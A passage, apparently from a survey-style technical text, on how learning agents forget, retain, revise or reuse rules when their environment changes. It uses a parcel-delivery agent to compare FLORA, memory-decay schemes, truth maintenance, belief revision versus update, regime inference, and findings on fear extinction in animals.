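| Decay by failure | The rule's predictions have gone wrong | Good rules sometimes fail |
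| Retraction | A belief behind the rule has fallen | The agent may have dropped the wrong belief |

### The FLORA window

*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes FLORA, a family of programs that learn a concept from the most recent examples in a stream. The program predicts whether each new example belongs to the concept, receives the correct answer, and adds the example to a window. For the delivery agent, the concept could be "parcels that arrive on time", and each parcel would be an example.

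FLORA keeps three sets of rules. Accepted rules match only positive examples in the window, negative rules match only negative ones, and potential rules match both. Each rule is a combination of features, such as "urgent and carrier A", with a count of the examples in the window that match it. The counts change as examples enter and leave, and the rule moves between sets:

- If carrier A has delivered every urgent parcel on time, the rule is accepted. The first late parcel makes it a potential rule.
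- If all later parcels are late too, the old successes eventually leave the window. When the last one goes, the rule becomes negative and predicts late delivery.
- If carrier A recovers instead and the late parcels leave the window, the rule becomes accepted again.
- If every example that matches the rule leaves the window, FLORA deletes the rule.

The potential set holds contradicted rules in reserve until the evidence is clearer. Deleting rules that match no examples in the window is riskier, because FLORA would delete a correct customs rule for Norway if the window contained no parcels for Norway.

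As with a replay buffer, a small window loses true rules and a large one holds on to outdated examples. FLORA2 adjusts the size after every example, using its accuracy over recent predictions and the ratio N/S, where N is the number of positive examples that the accepted rules cover and S is the number of features in those rules. After a change, the program needs many narrow rules to fit examples from both regimes, so N/S falls. Widmer and Kubat used these settings:

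- If N/S is below 1.2, or accuracy is below 70% and falling, FLORA2 discards the oldest 20% of the window.
- If N/S is above 8 and accuracy is above 70%, it shrinks the window by one example.
- If N/S is between 4 and 8 and accuracy is above 70%, it keeps the size fixed.
- Otherwise it lets the window grow.

Eleven cuts in a row would reduce a window of 200 parcels to about 21. A fixed-size window would still hold 189 of its old parcels at that point.

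In the main test, FLORA2 learned a concept describing blocks that varied in size, colour and shape. The concept changed after every 40 examples, from "small and red" to "green or circular" and then to "medium or large". Averaged over ten runs, the program's accuracy fell sharply at each change and soon climbed back towards 100%. The window typically grew for a few examples after a change and then narrowed. In further tests with yes-or-no features, the program recovered faster from smaller changes. When a new concept replaced the old one gradually, over 50 to 200 examples, the program usually regained high accuracy shortly after the transition ended.

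These tests had no random errors in a stable regime, whereas the delivery agent's Carrier A is late 5% of the time even when the depot is open. A single late parcel is enough to remove Carrier A's rule from the accepted set, and in the good regime a window of 40 urgent parcels would contain no late ones only 13% of the time. The 70% threshold causes the opposite problem in the mild version. An agent that kept predicting "on time" would still be right 75% of the time, so its accuracy would fall below the threshold and trigger a cut only by chance.

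FLORA4 relaxes the first requirement. It calculates a confidence interval for each rule's accuracy and another for the overall proportion of positive examples. A rule stays accepted as long as its accuracy interval lies entirely above the other interval, so it can make some errors without being rejected.

### Storing old concepts for reuse

FLORA3 adds a store of old concepts. When the window rules indicate that the current concept is stable, the program saves a copy. When they indicate a change, it looks for saved concepts that agree with the latest example and picks the one with the best ratio of positive to negative matches in the window. It resets that concept's counts to zero, relearns the examples in the window starting from the old rules, and removes any rule that still matches nothing. If the result is more concise than the current concept, FLORA3 adopts it. When the depot reopens,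 the delivery agent could recover its carrier A rule this way and adjust any details that had changed.

Widmer and Kubat tested this by repeating the three block concepts in the same order three times. The first concept returned in the fourth period, and from then on FLORA3 recovered faster than FLORA2 in almost every period. FLORA3 did worse in the third period, when there was nothing useful to reuse, because it sometimes brought back an old concept by mistake. It usually stored four to seven concepts, although there were only three.

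An earlier paper, *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), reports some bad failures that are not visible in the average. In two of its ten runs, FLORA3 did far worse than FLORA2 on the third concept because it had stored rules that were too general and later reused them. The paper also describes a test in which the program travelled twice around an imaginary planet with six kingdoms, each with its own rules about which containers held food. The borders were fuzzy, so the program sometimes met examples from two kingdoms at once. FLORA3 again did better where old rules returned, and Widmer and Kubat thought it handled limited noise quite well. But their later paper reports that noise and very slow change destabilised FLORA3 more than seemed necessary.

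All these results come from artificial worlds. Widmer and Kubat also tested FLORA3 on a set of medical records, but they found no noticeable change in the data, and FLORA3 did worse than an ordinary learner trained on all the records at once.

### Decay by age, disuse and failure

Instead of dropping old records at a cutoff, an agent can let each rule's weight fade. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose this as part of a design called Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM). They credit the formula to Huang and colleagues (2025):

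w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ).

Here Δτ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory. The scale η sets how long decay takes, and the shape κ determines whether most of it comes early or late. When the weight falls below the threshold θ_fresh, the agent deletes or archives the memory.

With κ = 1 and η = 43.3 days, a rule's weight halves every 30 days. Suppose the agent has a correct rule for the customs form that the shop needs for a yearly trade fair abroad. After 365 days, the rule's weight is 2^(−365/30), or about 0.02%, so almost any threshold would remove it before the agent needs it again. With the same 30-day half-life, about 9% of the weight would remain at κ = 0.5 and practically none at κ = 2.

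SSGM's formula measures how long a rule has gone unused, rather than how old it is. In the next table, the agent wrote its carrier A rule 200 days before the severe change and uses it for one urgent parcel a day. It wrote the customs rule for last year's fair and hasn't used it since. Decay by age and decay by disuse both have a 30-day half-life, and decay by failure uses the recency-weighted success rate with α = 0.1.

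| What lowers the weight | Customs rule after a year | Carrier A rule just before the change | Carrier A rule ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.02% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Disuse | 0.02% | 98% | 98% |
| Failure | unchanged | 95% | 36% |

Decay by age nearly eliminates the carrier A rule while it is still correct. Decay by disuse keeps the rule at almost full weight after it becomes false, because the agent uses it every day. Only failures distinguish the true rule from the false one, and methods that delete a rule after repeated failures also rely on them. But the agent sees failures only when it uses a carrier, so they can't show that a carrier it has abandoned has recovered.

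The result for disuse depends partly on what counts as a successful retrieval. Lam and colleagues also say the clock measures time since the last "valid use", which might mean a use with a good outcome. Even if only on-time deliveries reset the clock, carrier A's occasional successes in the severe version would keep the rule's weight at about 70% on average.

Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a conceptual framework and report no experiments. They list three hypotheses for others to test, about gradual distortion of memories, leaks between users, and the delay that checking adds.

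Disuse is an old criterion for forgetting. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program regularly increased the age of each stored item, reduced that age whenever it used the item, and deleted items that grew too old. Samuel wanted to stop memory from filling up. Disuse is a better criterion for saving space than for removing false items, because an unused item may waste space whether or not it is true.

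Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, combine disuse with other signs. Their score for a memory is

0.4 × content quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × recency of use + 0.1 × safety,

where quality and business value run up to 3 points, recency up to 2, and unsafe content receives a penalty. A detailed, valuable note that the agent never uses still keeps 2.1 of a possible 2.5 points, so the annual customs rule could survive. However, a detailed note recommending carrier A would score just as well after the change as before it.

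Gu and colleagues tested the system on 443,902 records from a China Mobile assistant in Guangdong province, deleting the lowest-scoring records whenever the memory exceeded 70% of capacity. The system removed all the dangerous content and answered queries faster. It also lost almost 30% of the records they had classed as important while keeping 99.99% of the generic ones, which is the reverse of the pruning of low-value content they describe. A sample from 31 provinces gave similar figures. They measured which records survived, but not whether forgetting outdated ones led to better answers.

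*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, which makes it less harmful to forget a memory that later turns out to matter. Hippocam repeatedly summarises older parts of the agent's history, so experience that the agent doesn't use gradually loses detail. It keeps the original messages beneath the summaries, and the agent can reopen them step by step. It uses no decay formulas or importance scores.

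With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, Hippocam matched or beat six other memory systems on seven of eight measures. It scored 88.7% on one test of long conversations with interleaved tasks, where the next best system scored 50.4%. On ScienceWorld it scored 81.9%, behind ACE's 91.9%. The tests of learning used environments whose rules stay fixed, so they don't show whether a false rule fades. If the agent keeps acting on "urgent → carrier A", that use will probably keep the rule prominent until feedback corrects it.

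### Wrong deletion and wrong retention

An agent that forgets can delete a rule that is still true or keep one that is false. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) compared these errors using 530 questions about facts that may change, such as where someone lives. Each question came with about ten stored statements, each with a known status such as current, superseded or expired. The model saw either all the statements, without labels, or only those left after a filter had deleted the outdated ones.

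With perfect labels, deletion helped all three models. Vinayaka then took a subset of 204 questions and replaced a growing share of their labels with random wrong ones. The last column of the table shows the effect of deletion at the highest error rate, where each label had a 50% chance of being replaced.

| Model | Accuracy with everything kept | Accuracy with perfect deletion | Effect of deletion with the most errors |
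|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0% | 77.5% | −18.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8% | 76.0% | −17.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.3% | 81.7% | −17.6 points |

Deletion stopped helping when the share of correct labels fell to about 76% for GPT-4o-mini, 67% for Haiku and 69% for Sonnet. These are not general thresholds. A simple program that ordered statements by date got 81% of the labels right, yet deleting statements using its labels gained GPT-4o-mini nothing. The program's main mistake was treating repeated statements as duplicates, so if a value changed from A to B and back to A, it ignored the return to A. This error would especially affect an agent whose environment returns to earlier conditions.

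Vinayaka tested the two kinds of error separately on 150 questions with Haiku. Wrongly deleting current facts was significantly more harmful than wrongly keeping outdated ones at both error rates tested. When 20% of the relevant labels were wrong, deletion still gained 18.0 points if the errors kept outdated facts, but only 4.7 if they removed current ones. At 40%, it gained 10.7 points in the first case and lost 3.3 in the second.

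Keeping every statement and labelling it didn't solve the problem. With GPT-4o-mini, labels raised accuracy by 15.7 points when they were perfect and lowered it by 11.8 when half had been exposed to error. The right answer was always in the prompt, but wrong labels steered the model away from it. Vinayaka recommends keeping everything unlabelled unless a test on similar cases shows that deletion helps. Using 102 calibration questions to choose between deleting and keeping everything gave 65.5% accuracy on 102 other questions, averaged over all error rates, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting.

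The evidence outside this test is weak. On 100 fresh questions from MemoryAgentBench, deletion raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 3 points, with an interval from −1 to +8. The model had found the necessary evidence for only 26 of the questions, so the filter had few chances to help or harm. Random label errors may also differ from a real system's mistakes.

For the delivery agent, wrongly keeping a rule can do more harm than wrongly deleting it. If it drops carrier A in the good regime and uses carrier B, it has 5 more late parcels per hundred. If it wrongly keeps carrier A, it has 15 more per hundred in the mild version and 85 more in the severe one. It should therefore switch once the probability of a severe change exceeds about 6%, or that of a mild change exceeds 25%. Wrong deletion does little harm here because carrier B is a good substitute. In Vinayaka's test, a model that had lost the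 current fact usually had no substitute, and an answer of "unknown" counted as wrong. A customs rule is more like those facts. The agent can also switch carriers without deleting the old rule, so the rule is still available if the switch was a mistake.

### Retracting what rests on a false belief

Removing a false rule may not remove what the agent inferred from it. Suppose the agent has noted that carrier A is reliable, and so promises customers that urgent parcels will arrive the next day. If it deletes only the note about carrier A, it will keep making that promise.

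*Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, finds that researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on forgetting it. According to the survey, they have studied how to revise stored information, but not how to propagate a revision to other stored information.

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 handles propagation by storing the reasons for each belief. A reason, or justification, lists beliefs that must hold and beliefs that must not. The system marks a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and "out" otherwise. The delivery agent might hold these beliefs:

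| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| The depot is open | Assumed, unless the agent learns that it has shut |
| Carrier A is reliable for urgent parcels | The depot is open, and past deliveries through it were on time |
| Urgent parcels arrive the next day | Carrier A is reliable for urgent parcels |
| Urgent parcels must be packed by 5 pm | The agent sends them by carrier A, whose van comes at 5 pm |
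| Parcels for Norway need a customs form | Customs regulations |

When the agent learns that the depot has shut, the system retracts the first belief and the belief that carrier A is reliable. It then retracts the next-day promise and, once the agent stops using carrier A, the packing deadline. The customs rule stays. If the agent also knew that carrier B delivers the next day, the promise would have a second justification and would stay too. The system stores retracted beliefs with their justifications, so the agent can restore the old conclusions without relearning them when the depot reopens.

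Doyle's system also does not count circular support as a reason to believe a rule. If the only support for a rule were a summary that depended on that rule, the system would retract both. This would prevent the loop that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe, in which an agent deletes a rule and then relearns it from episodes that the rule produced.

When beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions, retracts one, and records that these assumptions cannot all hold together. If carrier A should be reliable but ten parcels in a row are late, the false assumption could be that the depot is open or that the tracking data are correct. Logic alone doesn't determine which assumption to drop or how many late parcels contradict a 95% success rate, so the agent still needs a statistical method for the second question. A language-model agent would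 also have to record its reasons when it writes a note. CUPMEM doesn't need such records because it has a model search for entries that a change might affect.

SSGM includes a component with the same name, but it compares each proposed memory with a protected set of core facts and rejects any that conflict. If "carrier A is reliable" were a core fact, the agent could never store the news that carrier A had become unreliable. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering can stop an agent from accepting legitimate changes, and they call it an open challenge to distinguish these from changes that should be rejected.

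### Revising a mistake and updating for a change

*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1991) distinguishes two reasons to change a belief. An agent revises its beliefs when it learns that it was mistaken about a world that hasn't changed, and updates them when the world has changed. The same new sentence can lead to different conclusions in the two cases.

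Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of the two carriers had a night van in town this morning, but not which. It then receives the message "carrier A has no night van". If the message describes this morning, carrier B must have had the van. If it means that carrier A has withdrawn any van it had, carrier B may not have one either.

| Possible situation this morning | After revision | After update |
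|---|---|---|
| Only carrier A had a van | Ruled out | Neither carrier has one |
| Only carrier B had a van | Only carrier B has one | Only carrier B has one |
| Resulting rules | Send urgent parcels by carrier B | Avoid carrier A, and check carrier B before relying on it |

In general, let ψ stand for what the agent believes and μ for the new information. If the two are consistent, revision simply combines them:

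ψ ∘ μ = ψ ∧ μ.

If they conflict, revision selects the situations that satisfy μ and are closest to the agent's beliefs as a whole. Update instead takes each situation that the agent considers possible, changes it as little as necessary to make μ true, and keeps all the results. For two possibilities ψ₁ and ψ₂,

(ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂) ◇ μ = (ψ₁ ◇ μ) ∨ (ψ₂ ◇ μ).

This is why the possibility that neither carrier has a van appears only after an update. If the agent had been certain that carrier A had the only van, the two operations would give the same result, provided they used the same measure of closeness.

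Update also cannot repair a contradiction. If the agent believes both that carrier A is reliable and that it isn't, no possible situation fits its beliefs, so update has nothing to change and the beliefs remain inconsistent. Revision can restore consistency by adopting the new information and dropping whatever conflicts with it.

The distinction matters for the original delivery problem if the agent also dates its beliefs, which goes beyond Katsuno and Mendelzon's basic account. Suppose the agent learns in June that carrier A is unreliable for urgent parcels. If the earlier records were wrong, it should also revise its belief about March and keep only "urgent → carrier B". If the depot has since shut, the March belief was correct, so the agent should keep "depot open → carrier A" and add "depot shut → carrier B".

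Researchers disagree about the formal rules for updating. *A Knowledge Based Framework for Belief Change* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules depend on strong assumptions that may limit their use in artificial intelligence. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi examined ten update methods and found that most violate most of these rules. They consider all but one of the violated rules undesirable.

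The agent must also decide which operation to apply after a run of late parcels, and its old records can help. If it recommended carrier A after two on-time deliveries, the recommendation may have been wrong from the start, because a carrier with a constant 75% on-time rate would deliver two parcels in a row on time 56% of the time. If the record was 190 on-time deliveries out of 200, the agent should conclude that the carrier has changed and keep its belief about the past, because the chance of a record that good at a constant 75% rate is less than one in a billion.

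## Keeping both rules by learning when each applies

An agent that decides its carrier has changed can keep both the old rule and the new one by adding a condition to each: "urgent and depot open → carrier A" and "urgent and depot shut → carrier B". The rules no longer contradict each other, because they never apply to the same parcel. But if the agent can't observe the depot, it has to work out from its deliveries which rule applies today.

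### From a cluster of failures to a regime

The agent first has to notice that failures are clustering. Then it decides whether the cluster is bad luck, the return of a known regime, or a new regime. It stores the new outcomes under the regime it identified, so that they don't alter what it learned in the others, and returns to an older regime's rules when the evidence favours them again.

*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a method that follows these steps closely. It stores a separate reward estimate for every combination of action and regime. After each choice, it squares the difference between the predicted and actual reward and feeds the result to a cumulative-sum detector. When the detector raises an alarm, the method calculates how probable the latest outcomes would be under each stored regime. It reloads the best-fitting regime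 if the fit is good enough and otherwise creates a new one. OWL's separate heads and FLORA3's stored concepts use the same idea.

Squared error can miss a change when outcomes are binary. If the agent predicts a 50% chance that a parcel will arrive on time, the squared error is 0.25 whether or not it does. The carrier could then become much more or less reliable without triggering an alarm, at least until the agent's prediction moved.

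### Inferring the current regime

Suppose the delivery agent has been through a depot closure before and stored two regimes. Carrier A fails on 5% of urgent parcels when the depot is open and 95% when it is shut. The hazard rate h is 0.01 in both directions. If q is the probability, before a delivery, that the depot is shut, a late parcel changes it to

q′ = 0.95q / [0.95q + 0.05(1 − q)].

For an on-time parcel, 0.05 and 0.95 change places. Before the next delivery, the agent allows for another change:

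q = (1 − h)q′ + h(1 − q′).

An agent that was certain the depot was open starts with q = 0.01. One late parcel raises the probability of a closure to 16%, and a second raises it to 79%.

The table compares this agent with one that must relearn from scratch. The second agent has only its record of 200 parcels, 10 of them late, and assumes that every success rate is equally likely in a new regime. Both agents allow for a change just before each parcel. The earlier change-point example allowed for a change only after each parcel, so its figures lag these by about one parcel.

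| Late parcels in a row | Probability of a change: relearning | Probability of a change: stored regimes | Predicted success of next parcel: relearning | Predicted success of next parcel: stored regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 16% | 89% | 80% |
| 2 | 53% | 79% | 57% | 24% |
| 3 | 93% | 99% | 26% | 7% |
| 4 | 99% | 99.9% | 18% | 6% |

Stored regimes speed up detection by less than one parcel here. Their main benefit is that the agent can reuse what it learned earlier once it has detected the change. After four late parcels, the relearning agent still expects 18% of parcels to arrive on time, when the true figure is 5%. A regime can also hold many rules. If the agent learned during the last closure that carrier B collects at 3 pm and needs a different label, two late parcels are enough for it to recall both facts, which the relearning agent has to rediscover separately.

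The agent detects a change much more slowly when the old rule is only partly stale, because each late parcel is weaker evidence of a change and each on-time parcel is slight evidence against one. If the second regime has a failure rate of 25%, the first late parcel raises the probability of a change to only 5%. If every fourth parcel is then late, the probability is 21% after the second late parcel and 45% after the third, which is the ninth parcel overall. Carrier B is the better choice when the probability of a change is above 25%, so the agent switches after the third late parcel.

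Sometimes neither stored regime fits. Suppose five of the last ten parcels were late. Any particular sequence of five late and five on-time parcels has a probability of about 0.00000024 under either the 5% or the 95% regime. Under a regime with an unknown failure rate, the probability is about 0.00036, which is 1,500 times as high. Even if the agent had given a new regime only a 1% chance beforehand, it should now raise that to 94%. If all ten parcels were late, the sequence would have a probability of 0.60 under the stored closure regime (95%) and 0.09 under an unknown one, so the agent should reuse what it learned during the closure.

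An agent that always picks the carrier with the higher expected success can get stuck on carrier B. After one late parcel, carrier A's expected success is 80%, so the agent switches to B, which has 90%. If B's deliveries give no evidence about A's depot, the allowance for further changes moves q from 17% towards 50%, and the agent never goes back to A.

A single test parcel by carrier A would usually resolve this, because an on-time delivery lowers q to about 1%. Tests can also reveal that a closed depot has reopened. If the agent tests carrier A with one urgent parcel in 20, the first on-time test raises the probability that the depot is open to about 80%. Carrier A is the better choice only if that probability is above 94%, so the agent should test again before it switches back. While the depot is shut, these tests add about four late parcels per hundred, which the agent could avoid by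 phoning the depot instead.

### One model or policy for each context

Carrier A's regimes differ in a single failure rate, but in many environments a change alters what happens after every action, so the agent has to recognise a whole pattern of outcomes. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced RL-CD, which learns a separate model of the environment for each context. RL-CD treats the context whose model currently predicts best as the active one, and adds a new model when none predicts well.

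*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes several successors. MBCD replaces RL-CD's tables with an ensemble of learned probabilistic models, and its change detector has a bounded rate of false alarms. MBCD creates a policy for each new context and reuses it when the context recurs. SWOKS also trains one policy per context, and recognises contexts with statistical tests that compare distributions. The paper's own system, the Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent, stores individuals from a population search as its specialists, so it needs no separate training to build the archive. In the cart-pole task, its detector checks for departures from the known distribution and needs no model of the new one.

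These systems mostly wait for evidence, but the controller for simulated bodies in *SPIRE* (Jia, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also seeks it out. SPIRE has six slots for contexts, each with its own controller and its own predictions of what an action will do. For each context, it keeps a recency-weighted average of the prediction errors (α = 0.1) and compares this with the errors that are normal for that context, so a context with noisy outcomes doesn't look wrong just because its errors are large. The same comparison would help the delivery agent recognise a carrier that consistently fails a quarter of the time.

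SPIRE runs a test before switching contexts, even when another context fits better. When it detects a possible change, or returns to a starting position that looks the same in every regime, it tries small movements in opposite directions and records which ones improve the outcome. It pauses learning during these probes. After at most 24 of them, it compares the resulting pattern with its stored ones, then keeps the current context, retrieves an old one or opens a new slot. A probe does little harm in these tasks and gives a result at once, whereas a test parcel can take a day and annoy a customer.

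SPIRE can also build a new skill from two old ones. It adds up the stored patterns of each pair of contexts and looks for a sum that resembles the new pattern. In the tests, the controller learned tasks A and B, then an interfering task X, then a task C that combined A and B, and finally returned to A. It needed about 40% fewer interactions to learn C than fresh controllers did. When the experimenters reset the old controllers to an earlier state, early learning was worse in every matched test, so the benefit came from the stored skills.

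### Separate experts in a changing computer system

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) uses records of real web traffic to compare separate policies with a single one. The simulated agent manages requests to a group of servers. One job in ten takes ten times as long as it should, and the agent can limit the delay by sending a duplicate request to another server after a timeout. A short timeout speeds up more slow jobs but adds load, so the best timeout depends on the traffic. Every half-second, the agent picks one of six timeouts, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or chooses to send no duplicates. It tries to reduce the delay that the slowest 5% of jobs exceed.

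The experimenters cycled through three kinds of traffic. They compared a single network with a set of "experts", one network per kind of traffic, and gave some versions the arrival rate and job sizes as extra inputs. A classifier used the same features to choose the expert.

When each kind of traffic lasted as long as an agent needs to learn it, separate experts did much better than a single network, even one with the extra inputs. Those inputs hardly varied during each stretch of training, so the network had little chance to learn what they meant. When the traffic changed 1,000 times faster, the single network encountered all three kinds while it was learning, and with the extra inputs it matched the experts. Experts without those inputs did worse under fast switching because the classifier relied on slightly old information and often picked the wrong expert. Experts with the extra inputs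 did well at both speeds.

A single network with replay was less dependable. A large buffer held too few examples of a kind of traffic that first appeared late, while a small buffer lost the earlier kinds. Combining a large buffer with a small one worked well for the late traffic but poorly for traffic that returned after a long absence. Giving each kind of traffic its own buffer worked well for the returning traffic but poorly for the late traffic.

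The experts also did best on two records with natural changes. On one, where traffic changed slowly, they reduced the delay by 22% on average compared with a single network. MBCD did worse than the single network. With its default settings it created hundreds of models, and even after the experimenters tuned it to create about as many models as there were experts, it couldn't classify the traffic correctly. On the other, the traffic changed too often to fit MBCD's assumption that a context lasts for a minimum time, and MBCD started new models at random.

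Hamadanian and colleagues conclude that a designer should choose the features that identify a context, because generic detectors work poorly in noisy systems. This is good advice when such features exist. An agent can tell the type of traffic from arrival rates and job sizes before it acts, but an urgent parcel looks the same whether or not the depot is open. The experts' success is therefore stronger evidence for storing separate policies than for inferring hidden regimes from failures.

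### What animals retain after extinction

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in animals for over a century. A rat that hears a tone before each of several shocks soon freezes when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds repeatedly without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, a process called extinction. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of such learning, treats extinction as unlearning. Like the recency-weighted update, it has a single estimate of how strongly the tone predicts a shock, which rises during training and falls during extinction.

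*The computational nature of memory modification* lists three findings that count against this. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after time has passed. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives a shock without the tone. In renewal, the response returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened and goes back to where it first learned. Mark Bouton, who reviewed much of this evidence, proposed that extinction creates a second memory that competes with the first, and that the context helps determine which one the animal acts on.

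*Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that researchers have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons. But some people rarely show it. In *Regional prefrontal and hippocampal differences in gray matter volume*, one group showed renewal on 62% of trials and another on 0.2%. The researchers had sorted people into groups by this measure, so a gap was expected. But the two groups had similar error rates during extinction (16% and 17%), so how well someone learns a new rule may not indicate whether the old one will return. Renewal also depends on the sequence of places. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats that had training and extinction in the same place then responded less, not more, in a new place.

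Samuel Gershman and others explain extinction as inference about a latent cause, a hidden state of the world that produces what the animal observes. *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease* sets out a version in which each latent cause has its own weights linking a tone and a place to a shock. The animal uses Bayes' rule to judge which cause is active. If the shocks stop abruptly, the old cause predicts badly, so the animal infers a new one and learns about it separately, which leaves the old cause's weights intact.

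This account implies that a sufficiently gradual change should alter the old memory instead of creating a new one. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, using rats that had heard a tone paired with a shock three times. The next day, the rats heard the tone 24 times. The standard group received no shocks. The gradual group received shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. The reverse group received them on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent. No group received a shock on the last nine trials.

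In the first experiment, with 15 or 16 rats per group, the researchers tested for spontaneous recovery 30 days later. In the second, with 8 to 12 per group, they gave the rats two shocks without the tone and tested them the next day. The table shows the share of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing at the end of extinction and in the test.

| Extinction schedule | After 30 days | After two shocks without the tone |
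|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% → 28% | 13% → 54% |
| Gradual | 30% → 22% | 26% → 32% |
| Reverse | 27% → 34% | 23% → 56% |

Fear returned much less in the gradual group, particularly after the extra shocks. The gradual and reverse groups had received the same number of shocks during extinction, so the order must have made the difference. But the effect took time to appear. A day after extinction in the first experiment, the standard group froze less than the other two.

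Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the shocks weaker from day to day instead of rarer. With eight rats per group, this reduced spontaneous recovery in their first experiment (p = 0.043). In the second, the difference in spontaneous recovery was not significant, but gradual extinction reduced reinstatement (p = 0.033). A third experiment indicated that the benefit depends on the shocks getting progressively weaker, not just on their being weak. In an older study of rabbits, Kehoe and White also reduced the intensity of the stimulus gradually, but the response still recovered between sessions. *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* reports a similar effect in people to the one in rats.

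The return of fear can also be explained without latent causes. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes that the place where extinction happens acquires an inhibiting effect, which then fades with time. This model predicts less spontaneous recovery if the test happens somewhere other than where extinction did. According to the paper, no known study had tested this prediction. In both explanations, extinction leaves the original association at least partly intact rather than simply erasing it.

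The gradual schedule suggests that an agent that infers contexts can lose an old rule when its environment changes slowly. If carrier A's failure rate climbs through 6%, 7% and 8%, no single step may be surprising enough for the agent to infer a new regime. It would then keep adjusting its old estimate until that estimate no longer reflected carrier A's earlier good service. A therapist treating a phobia might want that result, but the shop would have to relearn the old rule if carrier A recovered.

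### Exceptions to written rules

An agent with written rules can handle a new regime by adding an exception to a general rule. For example, it keeps "urgent → carrier A" and adds "urgent and depot shut → carrier B". When the depot is shut, both rules match an urgent parcel, and the agent follows the more specific one. A rule is more specific than another if it has all the other's conditions and at least one more. The general rule still covers every other urgent parcel.

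Choosing the more specific rule can't settle a conflict between rules that only partly overlap, such as one for urgent parcels and one for island parcels, because each covers parcels the other doesn't.

A specific rule also tends to be based on less evidence. If one parcel to Leeds is late on a Tuesday, an agent could write "urgent, Leeds, Tuesday → carrier B", and that note would override a rule with 190 successes. One way to prevent this is to start the exception from the general rule's record, for example by assuming that carrier A has already taken 20 such parcels with a 95% success rate. One late parcel then lowers the estimate for carrier A to 90.5%, still just above carrier B's 90%, and a second lowers it to 86%.

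To find a missing condition, the agent can compare its failures with its successes. Suppose the depot opens and shuts several times, and the agent has records of 40 urgent parcels it sent by carrier A.

| Recorded feature | Late when true | Late when false |
|---|---|---|
| Depot shut | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Heavier than 5 kg | 6 of 12 | 14 of 28 |
| Going north | 9 of 16 | 11 of 24 |

Only the depot's status separates the late parcels from the others. But when the agent has few records and many features, an irrelevant feature can also separate them by chance. Suppose there are four late parcels, four on-time ones and 100 irrelevant features, each true half the time. Each feature has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so the agent should expect about 0.8 false explanations on average. With eight parcels in each group, the expected number falls to 0.003.

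If the regime has changed only once, more parcels don't help the agent learn which feature determines the rule that applies. If the depot shut in the same week that the shop bought a new label printer, both features separate the old records from the new ones equally well. The agent has to wait until one changes without the other, or create that case itself by sending a parcel with an old label.

If no recorded feature explains the failures, the agent can use recent outcomes as the condition, as in "if the last two urgent parcels by carrier A were late → carrier B". A language-model agent could store its notes under such conditions, along with the number of deliveries supporting each one. It should put only the current regime's notes in the prompt, because marking old values as outdated barely helped the models that Wang and Sun tested. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*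 explains that text in the prompt both serves as memory and steers the frozen model, and that the most noticeable past episode may be the one the agent should no longer trust.

### Where separate contexts go wrong

Each new context leaves the agent with fewer records per context. With 200 records, its estimate of a 5% failure rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If it splits those records evenly among ten contexts that are really the same, each estimate has a standard error of 4.9 points, about as large as the difference between carriers A and B. A detector that creates hundreds of models, as MBCD did, may therefore give the agent less accurate estimates than a single model would.

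An agent can also file outcomes under the wrong context. Hamadanian and colleagues found that their experts still performed well when the classifier was wrong 10% of the time, but the delivery agent tolerates less error. If the depot is open half the time and 10% of the records from each regime are filed under the other, carrier A appears to fail on 14% of urgent parcels when the depot is open, and the agent would choose carrier B even in the good regime. Any error rate above about 6% would cause this because the true difference between the carriers is so small.

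In some regimes, the agent has no usable cue for which rule applies. Carrier A, for example, performs badly on two days in nine, at random. If the shop sends ten urgent parcels a day and learns the result of each before sending the next, the agent can tell from the first one or two what kind of day it is. But if the shop sends only one a day, yesterday's result gives no information about today's. Carrier A then has a 25% failure rate, and the agent should use carrier B unless it can find some other sign of a bad day.
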